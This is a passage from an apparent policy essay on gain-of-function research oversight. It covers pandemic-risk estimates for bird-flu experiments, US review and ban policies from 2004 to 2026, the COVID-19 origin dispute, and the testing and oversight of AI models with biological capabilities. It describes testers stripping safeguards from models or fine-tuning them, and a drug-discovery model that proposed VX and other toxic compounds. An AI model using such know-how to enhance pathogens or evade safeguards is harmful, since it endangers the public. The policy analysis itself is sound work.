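Finally, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated how many people a pandemic would kill. The world had about seven billion people when they wrote, and past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38% of the population. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those it infected, depending on whether the laboratory strain was much milder than wild H5N1 or as deadly as H5N1 appeared to be. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but multiplying its inputs gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion, so the lower figure looks like a slip.

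They multiplied these figures to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many imagined years, nearly all with no deaths and a few with a catastrophe. Data from the government's infectious disease institute pointed to a higher risk, with three infections among its BSL-3 workers in 634,500 hours, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work.

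Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their estimate of the risk might be too high or too low. Flu researchers often use better equipment than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. On the other hand, the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which would make the infection rate for BSL-3 look too low. Other countries may also have weaker standards. They concluded that the risks of making bird flu more transmissible clearly outweighed the benefits, but that the balance might be different for other experiments. The following month, Lipsitch called for an end to all work on potential pandemic pathogens, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*.

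### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier responded in January 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. His *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* started from the same American data and reduced the estimate at every step. He calculated that one of the ten people with access would be infected less than once in a million years, and that such an infection would pass to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, Michael Selgelid's 2016 ethical analysis, quotes a comment that 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe.

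The table shows where the gap comes from. Its last column gives the approximate factor by which each of Fouchier's choices lowers the risk for one laboratory over one year.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past infections counted | Four, of any kind | Fewer than one, because none involved a virus | 4 |
| People at risk | An average laboratory, about 34 with access | His laboratory, ten with access | 3.4 |
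| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No separate allowance | Assumed to help at least tenfold | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No separate allowance | Prevents 65% of infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No separate allowance | Prevents 80% of infections | 5 |
| Virus released by a treated worker | No separate allowance | A hundredth of the usual amount | 100 |
| Quarantine | No separate allowance | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 |
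| Spread among people | Like a pandemic flu | Half as good | 2 |

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 40 million. Two of them, the lower release of virus and the quarantine, account for a factor of 10,000. Fouchier chose round numbers for the factors of 10 and 100, and he acknowledged that nobody had measured how well individual safety measures worked.

Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged nearly every row. If an event has not been seen in a given number of trials, a common statistical rule sets its highest plausible rate at three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, this gives about 0.15%, close to their original estimate of 0.2%. They also thought Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the American data already had vaccines and prompt treatment. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and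 drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their best objection was that several safeguards depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can cut the risk no more than tenfold, however well they work otherwise. Multiplying the factors misses this because it assumes the safeguards fail independently. In the recent CDC incidents, staff had unknowingly sent dangerous material to other laboratories, and nobody there would have been ready with the right vaccine or a quarantine plan.

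Fouchier was right that a well-equipped flu laboratory should not be assigned the accident rate of an average one. He also had some grounds for questioning the 60% death rate, though Lipsitch and Inglesby saw little evidence that doctors had missed many mild cases. But his estimate, which runs to billions of years, depends on the safeguards working almost perfectly, and no laboratory has operated long enough to test it.

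Fouchier's argument that ferret-adapted viruses probably spread poorly among people also weakens the case for the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby reasoned that if only a quarter of the viruses made in ferrets were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered very high. But if officials raised an alarm each time they found a wild virus with the same features, three in four alarms would be false.

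Fouchier added that natural flu pandemics had come about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to start in nature. That rate means a chance of roughly 3% a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would add between 0.1% and 1% a year. The natural risk would still be larger, but the experiments would have to reduce it noticeably just to offset the risk they add.

### The funding pause and the Gryphon study

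On October 17, 2014, before these papers appeared, the government stopped new funding for research reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The head of an agency could make an exception for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. HHS hoped to have a new policy in less than a year, but did not lift the pause until December 2017.

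To inform the new policy, NIH commissioned a risk and benefit study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis, according to NSABB (2016). Gryphon's principal investigator presented the results to the board in January. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the total danger. It found that most alterations added little risk. Making a virus spread better among people mattered most, especially if the virus was also very deadly. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic.

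Gryphon also considered deliberate acts. If a thief secretly infected a member of the public, nobody would be watching that person for symptoms, as colleagues would watch a worker infected by accident. Such an act would therefore need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents. Gryphon advised giving biosecurity as much attention as biosafety. This was a useful correction to the 2014 debate, which had been almost entirely about accidents, although the frequency of deliberate acts is even harder to estimate.

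NIH had also asked for an absolute measure of accident risk. Gryphon could not supply one because the necessary data did not exist, as the firm's scientists explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents or even a count of its high-containment laboratories. Most of the risk came from human error. For example, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. But the scientists found only one set of human error rates measured in biological laboratories, so they took most of their figures from aerospace and nuclear power.

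Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database of accidents and near misses like the one American aviation set up after a 1974 crash near Washington. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the whole industry. Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the infectious disease institute's budget, would fill many of the gaps.

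Others derived an absolute estimate from Gryphon's report anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, took it to imply a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that American research of this kind would accidentally cause a pandemic. They doubled this to include misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, a much narrower gap than the one between Lipsitch's and Fouchier's estimates, but a policy that makes sense at 0.8% a year could look excessive at 0.016%.

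### Criteria for going ahead

In February 2013, as flu researchers ended their voluntary pause, HHS issued criteria for funding work that could make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. The virus had to be one that natural evolution could produce. The research question had to matter greatly to public health, and there could be no feasible safer way to answer it. The laboratory had to be able to manage the risks of both accident and misuse. The researchers had to expect to share the results widely, and the type of funding had to allow proper oversight. A proposal had to meet every condition to be funded, and officials above the funding agency made the decision.

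Epstein considers the condition about natural evolution the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it rules out pathogens dreamed up out of the blue. Studying a pathogen that nature is very unlikely to produce doesn't prepare anyone for a real outbreak. Such a pathogen would be likely to cause an outbreak only through an accident or theft in the research program itself. The principle therefore lets people reject the worst experiments without calculating a probability.

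The condition that a pathogen could arise naturally is hard to apply, because the H5N1 experiments were partly meant to find out what nature could produce. A strict reviewer in 2010 might have rejected them for lack of evidence, while a lenient one could have approved almost anything on the grounds that evolution is unpredictable. In 2016 the NSABB tried to tighten the condition by requiring scientific evidence that the pathogen could arise naturally. It also recommended explicitly weighing the potential risks against the benefits to society, and judging proposals by the pathogen they were likely to create, regardless of the starting organism.

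The White House largely adopted this advice in January 2017 as guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, known as P3CO, and HHS put it into effect that December. The guidance changed the "No Blue Sky" condition again, requiring that a pathogen be a credible source of a future human pandemic, natural or otherwise. This change matters more now that people worry about AI-designed pathogens. The 2013 rule would have required reviewers to refuse a proposal to build one for study unless it could also evolve naturally, while under the 2017 rule they could approve the proposal if they considered such a design a credible threat.

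HHS reviewed four projects under the P3CO policy in seven years. It approved two in 2018, after changes meant to lower the risks and increase the benefits. It funded only the less risky parts of a third and turned down the fourth in 2024. Epstein writes that people who had helped design the policy were surprised that so few projects were reviewed. In a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institution did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most such research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

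The 2024 policy left out the "No Blue Sky" principle but kept most of the other conditions nearly word for word. Epstein calls the omission difficult to explain. He accepts that it might make no practical difference, because the policy still required the benefits to justify the risks. But without the principle, researchers could argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to justify any risk of causing a pandemic now. This argument can easily tilt a weighing of risks and benefits, because nobody can put an upper limit on what basic science might be worth.

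### The origin of COVID-19

Until 2020, the argument over gain-of-function research was mainly among scientists and officials. COVID-19 made it political, because the first known cases were in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute had collected and altered some of the closest known relatives of the new virus, and NIH had paid for part of its work through a grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses.

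Most of the evidence for a natural origin concerns the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients lived near the market or had visited it. Swabs taken there in early 2020 contained genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals, in some cases in the same stalls. Most pandemics of animal viruses whose source is known began in a similar way, and according to Epstein, many virologists think this one did too. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and investigators may have found more early cases around it because they looked there.

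The evidence for a laboratory origin is circumstantial. It includes the outbreak's location, the institute's research on related viruses, and China's refusal to share records. In 2018 the institute was also a partner in a proposal to alter coronaviruses, which a US defense agency declined to fund. But nobody has shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. NIH said the viruses studied under its grant were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have been its source.

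Official assessments of the origin of COVID-19 are also divided. In a report declassified in June 2023, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory accident. The CIA was then undecided, but in January 2025 it said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence pointed to a natural origin, but said it could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it asked for.

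Politicians were less cautious. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, the Republican senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein attributes the dispute to their using different definitions. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work did, while Fauci meant research that required P3CO review, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan grant did not need it. In December 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory, though its Democratic members did not agree. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

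Knowing where the virus came from would settle less about gain-of-function research than either party implies. Experiments that make viruses more transmissible would be no safer if the virus came from the market. If it came from the institute, the accident could have involved a natural virus that researchers had collected from bats and never altered. The dispute created pressure for stricter rules, which eventually led to the 2026 policy, but it also made the policy harder to discuss on its merits.

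### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

AI developers have a similar problem when they test what a model could do for an attacker. Safeguards keep a model from showing its most dangerous abilities, so testers may have to remove the safeguards, give the model better tools, or train it further on the dangerous subject. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The testers end up with a more dangerous system, much as the flu researchers ended up with a more transmissible virus.

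*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, describes an exercise for a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons. The researchers had a drug-discovery model propose toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown compounds that the model predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made the new compounds, so the predictions remain untested. The exercise alarmed people because a small company had done it with its ordinary tools, and the researchers admitted that they had not thought much about misuse before.

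The comparison with viruses has limits. A model can't infect a technician and spread from there, and testers can delete a dangerous version when they finish. A modified model would normally cause harm only if someone stole, leaked or used it. A test is therefore likely to be much less risky than a gain-of-function experiment, and the benefit is more direct, because a developer can act on the result before releasing the model.

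Some of the 2013 conditions are still useful for judging such a test. Testers can ask whether a safer method would do, such as having the model help with a harmless microbe that poses the same practical difficulties. The counterpart of the "No Blue Sky" principle is that testers learn much more from drawing out an ability that real attackers could draw out themselves than from using skill, data and computing power that no attacker has. OpenAI's test was easy to defend on these grounds because anyone can retrain an open model. The requirement that the decision be made above the funding agency has been harder to copy, since the company that built the model usually decides how to test it.

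Biologists' older assessments are less useful for judging computational studies. The 2014 pause did not cover purely computational work, and Casagrande listed it among the safer alternatives to gain-of-function experiments, with no risk of accident and "an information risk only." This was reasonable when computers could do little more than analyze known viruses. As AI models get better at designing new biological molecules, the information they produce could become a larger part of the danger.

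### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Estimates of how much AI adds to biological risk vary for some of the same reasons as the flu estimates. The harm has not happened, so researchers have no cases to count and must multiply uncertain estimates for several steps.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and expected it to rise to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those yearly chances compound to about 3% and 14%.

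Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute checked with the organization behind the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied the higher risk. But a model that does well on written questions about laboratory problems may not be able to help a novice at the bench, and some experts might have changed their answers if they had known how soon a model would pass. Their mistaken forecasts are better evidence that experts underestimated the pace of AI than that the yearly risk is 1.5%.

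An earlier forecasting tournament shows how much risk estimates depend on who makes them. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues asked about engineered pathogens, whether or not AI was involved. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that one would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while generalists with excellent forecasting records gave 0.8%. For human extinction, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. Specialists know more about pathogens, but people who worry about a danger are also more likely to specialize in it. The generalists earned their records on questions settled within a year or two, so they may not be good at judging rare catastrophes decades away.

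Like Gryphon, AI developers often avoid absolute risk figures. They measure uplift instead, which is easier but doesn't settle how much total risk is acceptable. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the same gap distracted from the policy questions in the gain-of-function debate.

The 2025 survey was more useful on what might reduce the risk. The median expert thought the yearly chance would fall from 1.5% to 0.4% if companies kept the most capable models closed and protected them against misuse, and if governments required screening of synthetic DNA orders. These are still guesses, but they suggest that the experts thought most of the added risk was preventable, and a policymaker can use that without knowing whether the starting figure is right.

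## What triggers review of an experiment

A committee can weigh an experiment's risks and benefits only if someone brings the experiment to it. Each American policy on dangerous research therefore contains what Epstein calls a trigger, a description of the research that must go to special review. Officials have rewritten the trigger several times since 2004, but its list of worrying results has changed little. They have changed their minds about which microbes the trigger should cover, and in 2026 they changed what happens to a project that meets it.

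### Seven experiments, then fifteen agents

The Fink report of 2004 named seven "experiments of concern," including making a vaccine ineffective, helping a pathogen spread and changing which species it infects. The committee defined these experiments by their results, without naming particular microbes. It recommended that the local committees already reviewing recombinant DNA work also review such experiments before they began. It also proposed a national board, which became the NSABB, but did not propose banning any of the seven experiments.

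In 2007 the NSABB defined dual-use research of concern (DURC), and later policies relied on its definition. As Epstein quotes it, the definition covers research that scientists can reasonably anticipate will produce something others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming, the environment or equipment. The word "directly" matters because almost any finding in biology could contribute to a weapon by some long route. The phrase about reasonable anticipation makes researchers responsible only for misuse they could reasonably foresee. The board also revised the Fink list, adding experiments that make a population more susceptible to a disease and experiments that create a new pathogen or bring back an extinct one.

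The government did little with these recommendations until March 2012, just after the board's second meeting on the H5N1 papers. It then issued a policy that added a list of 15 pathogens and toxins, among them H5N1, anthrax and Ebola. If a project used any of them, officials asked whether the work was likely to have any of seven effects and, if so, whether it met the board's definition. A project that met all three tests needed a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency could refuse to pay for it. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions matching duties.

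Epstein points out that these rules would have required review of the H5N1 experiments. He also notes that they set no higher standard for experiments that risked a pandemic than for those with much smaller dangers, a gap that the separate P3CO review was later meant to fill. The list of agents omitted the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also omitted mousepox, so a federally funded laboratory could have repeated the Australian experiment without triggering a DURC review.

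The table compares the versions in general terms. Their wording differs, so the matches are approximate.

| Result of the research | Fink report, 2004 | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immunity or vaccine defeated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to drugs, or escape from detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
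| Easier spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardier agent, or one easier to disperse | Yes, as "weaponization" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More susceptible population | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extinct agent revived | No | Yes, if on the list | Yes, if it could cause a pandemic | Yes |
| **Agents covered** | Any microbe | 15 | A longer list, plus any pathogen that might gain pandemic potential | Any |
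| **What follows** | Review | Review | Review | Ban, or review if the result is only a possibility |

### The merged policy of 2024

In May 2024 the government issued a policy that, as NIH put it, merged, revised and superseded the DURC and P3CO rules. It had two categories. Category 1 kept the old method of pairing agents with effects but lengthened both lists to include every select agent, many other pathogens that laboratories handle under strict containment, and nine effects. Category 2 covered work on any pathogen if researchers could reasonably expect the result to be a pandemic threat, and it required approval above the funding agency.

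This was a sensible compromise. A laboratory working with anthrax could look up whether the rules applied, while a laboratory altering an obscure bat virus had to think about where the work might lead. Nobody found out how well it worked. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research, and on May 7 NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy. COGR, an association of research institutions, had been working with biosafety professionals to analyze the policy's requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) observed that institutions had already drawn up procedures to meet them. As of May 9, no other agency had told institutions how it would carry out the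 order.

### The 2026 policy

The executive order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning, broadly, work that makes a disease agent more harmful or more transmissible. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would take no new applications for such research. In June 2025, according to a University of Maine summary, NIH also ended support for such projects run by foreign organizations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was in place. Grantees had 13 days, until June 30, to report any work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The order gave the White House 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

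The new policy, dated July 20, 2026, defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. The research seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it could have "significant negative societal consequences." Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven outcomes were already in the Fink report. They match the seven effects of 2012 even more closely, almost word for word. But they now apply to every biological agent, and the policy bars all federal funding for the work. Bhattacharya (2026), speaking as NIH director in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called this the first explicit prohibition.

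Vague wording does more damage in a ban than in a review. An official who reads "alters the host range" too broadly can now end a project, whereas in 2012 the same mistake would only have delayed a scientist's work.

Whether an experiment needs review therefore depends largely on how likely an outcome is. The U.S. government set three bands of likelihood but gave no numbers for them, so two competent virologists could easily put the same proposal in different bands. If experts would call an outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the research needs no special review. If they would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood," the work is potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after review. The ban applies if the risk is substantial or the outcome is the aim of the experiment.

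The second condition, on societal consequences, is just as open to interpretation. The policy's examples include an outbreak that fills enough hospital beds to impair the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An information hazard can count too, so a publication might meet the condition even if no microbe escaped. Under a footnote, reviewers must weigh the harm against any contribution to vaccines, drugs and similar defenses. The ban is therefore less absolute than it sounds, because a scientist who expects large medical benefits can argue that the project falls outside it.

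Scientists who want federal money must state in writing whether their project meets either definition, and an official at their institution certifies the application. If the project might meet one, the scientists and the institution's review panel analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they add a fuller assessment and a plan to change the experiment so it can't become the prohibited kind. A single review body for the whole government then has 90 days, where practicable, to advise the agency, or 30 days if the work is critical to national security or responds directly to a declared emergency. If a funded experiment unexpectedly becomes the prohibited kind, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report such work each year when someone else pays for it, which gives the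 government its first regular view of some privately funded research.

The funding agencies set up the review body, officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations, though the government calls it an independent third party. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed a separate, independent agency that would review risky projects before any federal agency funded them.

The penalties go beyond the loss of grants and eligibility. Every award must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses and lets private citizens sue on its behalf. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, lists liability under the act among the risks for institutions. A violation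 by one scientist may also count against their employer.

Under these rules, a cautious university will report borderline work or drop it, while a careless one can avoid review by answering that the definitions don't apply. The review body may audit no more than a quarter of such answers in a year.

The policy is also inconsistent about who must set up a review panel. One passage requires a panel at institutions that propose or support research with dangerous potential, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science funds. The agencies were supposed to clear up such questions in guidance due by November 17, 2026, a month after the review body was due. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future rule changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance, which suggests that NIH had missed the deadline. NIH's *USG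 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready, and some have now waited well over a year.

NIH is making a similar change to its older rules, the Guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. These now apply to research that uses a particular technique, recombinant or synthetic DNA. A draft replacement from August 2026, included in Harvard's list, would cover a broader range of research on biohazards and require stricter review for riskier work.

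### Supporters and critics

The policy replaces several standards that the U.S. government calls complex and subjective with a single one it calls clear. It is doubtful that the new standard is clearer, because "significant negative societal consequences" takes more judgment to apply than a list of 15 names.

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticized risky experiments, welcomes case-by-case review for the gray areas because no list can cover everything that biologists will come up with. Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the revival of the 1918 flu virus. Bhattacharya also defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the principles behind the policy: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must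 watch for risks, and those who fail to report them will be held accountable.

The American Society for Microbiology objected the day after the release. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it called the categories broad and warned that shutting down such research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

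Infection control specialists made similar complaints in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026). One of them, Brenna Doran, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. A fair answer is that very few projects had ever reached P3CO review.

The microbiologists' worry about outbreaks is harder to answer. When a new virus appears, scientists often adapt it to laboratory animals so they can test vaccines, and this changes the hosts it can infect. They may also study how it could become resistant to a drug. Both results are among the seven outcomes. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but a scientist may not know in advance which experiments will count as development and which as dangerous research.

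The fast track for emergencies helps only after someone declares an emergency. In 2020 the government declared one on January 31, about three weeks after scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. A 30-day review starting with the declaration would have ended around the start of March. The national security route might have been quicker, and much of the early work in an outbreak, such as sequencing samples and testing existing drugs, would need no review. The society's fear is therefore reasonable for a limited set of experiments, some of which matter a lot in the first weeks.

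### Naming agents or describing results

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes the change as a move from basing review on a limited list of pathogens to basing it on the possible consequences of research. The two methods have different weaknesses.

The select agent rules still use a list because it is easy to apply, and a student, a customs officer or a court can check it. But a list can include only what the people writing it already know about. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) adds that biologists increasingly take parts from one organism to give another a new trait, so a reviewer may learn little about the danger from the species name. A list can also make people complacent about everything that isn't on it. The paper cites a National Academies panel led by Stanley Lemon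 and David Relman, which thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology.

A trigger that describes results avoids these problems but requires someone to predict the result. The mousepox experiment had an alarming outcome, but it might well have gone ahead without review under either approach. It used no listed agent, and the scientists had thought a lethal virus unlikely, while the 2026 policy excludes outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely. The newer policy would have helped once the mice died, because a federally funded team would have had to stop and report the result.

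A definition based on outcomes can also cover too much research. Scientists study how bacteria in hospitals become resistant to drugs so that doctors can prevent it, and the item on drug resistance, taken alone, covers much of that work. Only the condition about societal consequences, the vaguest part of the definition, keeps this research out of the ban.

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how scientists and governments handle security concerns, doubts that any trigger for review can be adequate. In the essay *When All Research Is Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), Evans argued that research that benefits society also brings risks, so managing those risks means rethinking the whole research system. Reviewing only a small class of experiments suggests to other researchers that misuse is somebody else's problem. For example, the drug researchers who had their model propose toxic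 molecules had hardly considered misuse before.

This is a good argument for teaching all biologists to think about misuse, but a weaker one against triggers. Reviewers have limited time, and, as Pannu and colleagues point out, scientists can do almost all biology with very little risk to the public. If every project is dual use, someone still has to decide which ones to read first. The 2026 policy tries to do both by sending a small class of projects to a national body and requiring institutions to evaluate all their life-science research and train their researchers every year. With tens of thousands of grant applications a year, scientists could easily end up completing the written declarations without thinking.

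### Three projects under three sets of rules

Suppose a federally funded laboratory discovers a bat virus that makes animals mildly ill and wants to make the virus spread more easily among mammals. Another team uses a biological AI model to design a new virus but doesn't build it, and a third laboratory later does.

| Project | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bat virus spread better | No DURC review, because the virus is not on the list | Review if it could become a pandemic threat | Banned if serious harm could follow |
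| Designing a virus on a computer | No required review | No required review, but official advice to oversee such models | Allowed, unless a country or organization of concern takes part |
| Building the designed virus | No DURC review, unless it counts as a listed agent | Review if it could become a pandemic threat | Banned or reviewed, depending on how likely a dangerous result is |

Within fourteen years, the bat virus project goes from needing no DURC review to probably being banned. The scientists could argue that the virus is too mild to cause serious harm, but they would have to persuade a panel that it would still be harmless after they made it more transmissible.

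The policy's wording does not clearly cover building the designed virus. The NSABB's 2007 list included the creation of a novel pathogen, but the 2012 policy dropped that item and the 2026 policy did not restore it. Most of the seven outcomes describe a change to an existing agent, such as making it hardier or harder to treat, and a virus designed from scratch has no earlier version for comparison. However, the footnote that bans mirror organisms puts them under "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent, although nobody has ever made one. The government apparently reads that phrase broadly enough to cover new organisms. The agencies could confirm this with one sentence in their guidance.

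Computer-based design gets the least oversight. In 2024 the White House recommended oversight of computational models that could help design new agents or enhanced pandemic pathogens. The 2026 policy replaces that recommendation with a promise that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but does not say the group can stop any work. The policy exempts research that produces only information, even though it acknowledges that information can cause serious harm.

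The exemption also depends more on who does the work than on what they do. An American team may use federal money to design a dangerous virus on a computer, but an institution in a country of concern cannot use it for a harmless computer study of crop genes.

The exemption can still be defended. The methods that could design a harmful virus also design vaccines and drugs, and Nextgov reports that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science with AI. A design also can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and at that point the ban applies to federally funded scientists. But the ban doesn't cover private laboratories without federal support, or laboratories abroad that American agencies don't fund. For them, the main obstacles are the skill the work requires and the checks companies make on DNA orders.

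### Capabilities of concern in AI models

Pannu and colleagues propose applying the biologists' trigger to AI models themselves. For each outcome in the 2024 policy, they asked what a model would need to be able to do to help cause it. If the policy covers experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, the matching "capability of concern" is the ability to design a pathogen with that property. Developers would test for such capabilities before releasing a model. They would start with those that could contribute to a pandemic in people, or to something similar in animals or plants, because a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread can do less harm.

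The May 2025 proposal described only one of its examples, generating forms of a virus that can evade immunity, as fully achieved and scientifically validated. At the time, researchers had explored designing more toxic molecules only on computers. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, had promised to evaluate their systems for serious risks before release, but nobody had published an outside biosecurity assessment of such a model.

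President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10^23 calculations. This trigger resembles a list of agents in that anyone with the training records can check it. It also has a similar weakness, because a smaller model trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a large one. Developers have built DNA models above the threshold, but the requirement ended when the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act covers powerful general-purpose models but excludes models used only for scientific research.

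A trigger based on capabilities is better targeted, but reviewers can't apply it to a model quite as they do to an experiment, because a proposal states the experiment's purpose, while people can use a model for many purposes. A model that can predict which changes help a flu virus evade immunity could help vaccine makers choose next year's strains, but it could also help someone choose a strain that the vaccine will miss. Banning every model with such an ability would therefore prevent far more useful work than banning a few experiments. Pannu and colleagues suggest changing the most worrying models before release or limiting who can use them.

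It is also hard to prove that a model has the capability. Someone would have to build a more transmissible virus to test the model's design for it, and the 2026 policy forbids federally funded scientists to do that. Evaluators can compare the model's predictions with published results on known viruses, or build its designs for harmless ones. Neither method shows for certain how the model would perform with a dangerous virus, and American research policy leaves developers to decide how to handle that uncertainty. The White House has to review the policy only once every four years, and AI changes a lot in that time.

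AI companies already combine the two approaches. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds describe what a model would let people do, without naming any pathogen, while its biology filters for Claude Fable 5 block whole subjects such as virology. People deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can spend weeks considering consequences. A filter has to work while the user waits, and a list of subjects is much easier to apply that quickly.

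## Practical know-how as a barrier to misuse

A private laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore the ban on dangerous research, but its staff still need the skill to do the work. Biologists, security officials and social scientists have argued for more than twenty years over how much this need for skill protects against misuse. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. If few people have it, publishing a genome or releasing a chatbot enables few people to do harm. The protection is weaker than it seems if many people have that knowledge or if AI can make up for the lack of it.

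### The dispute over de-skilling

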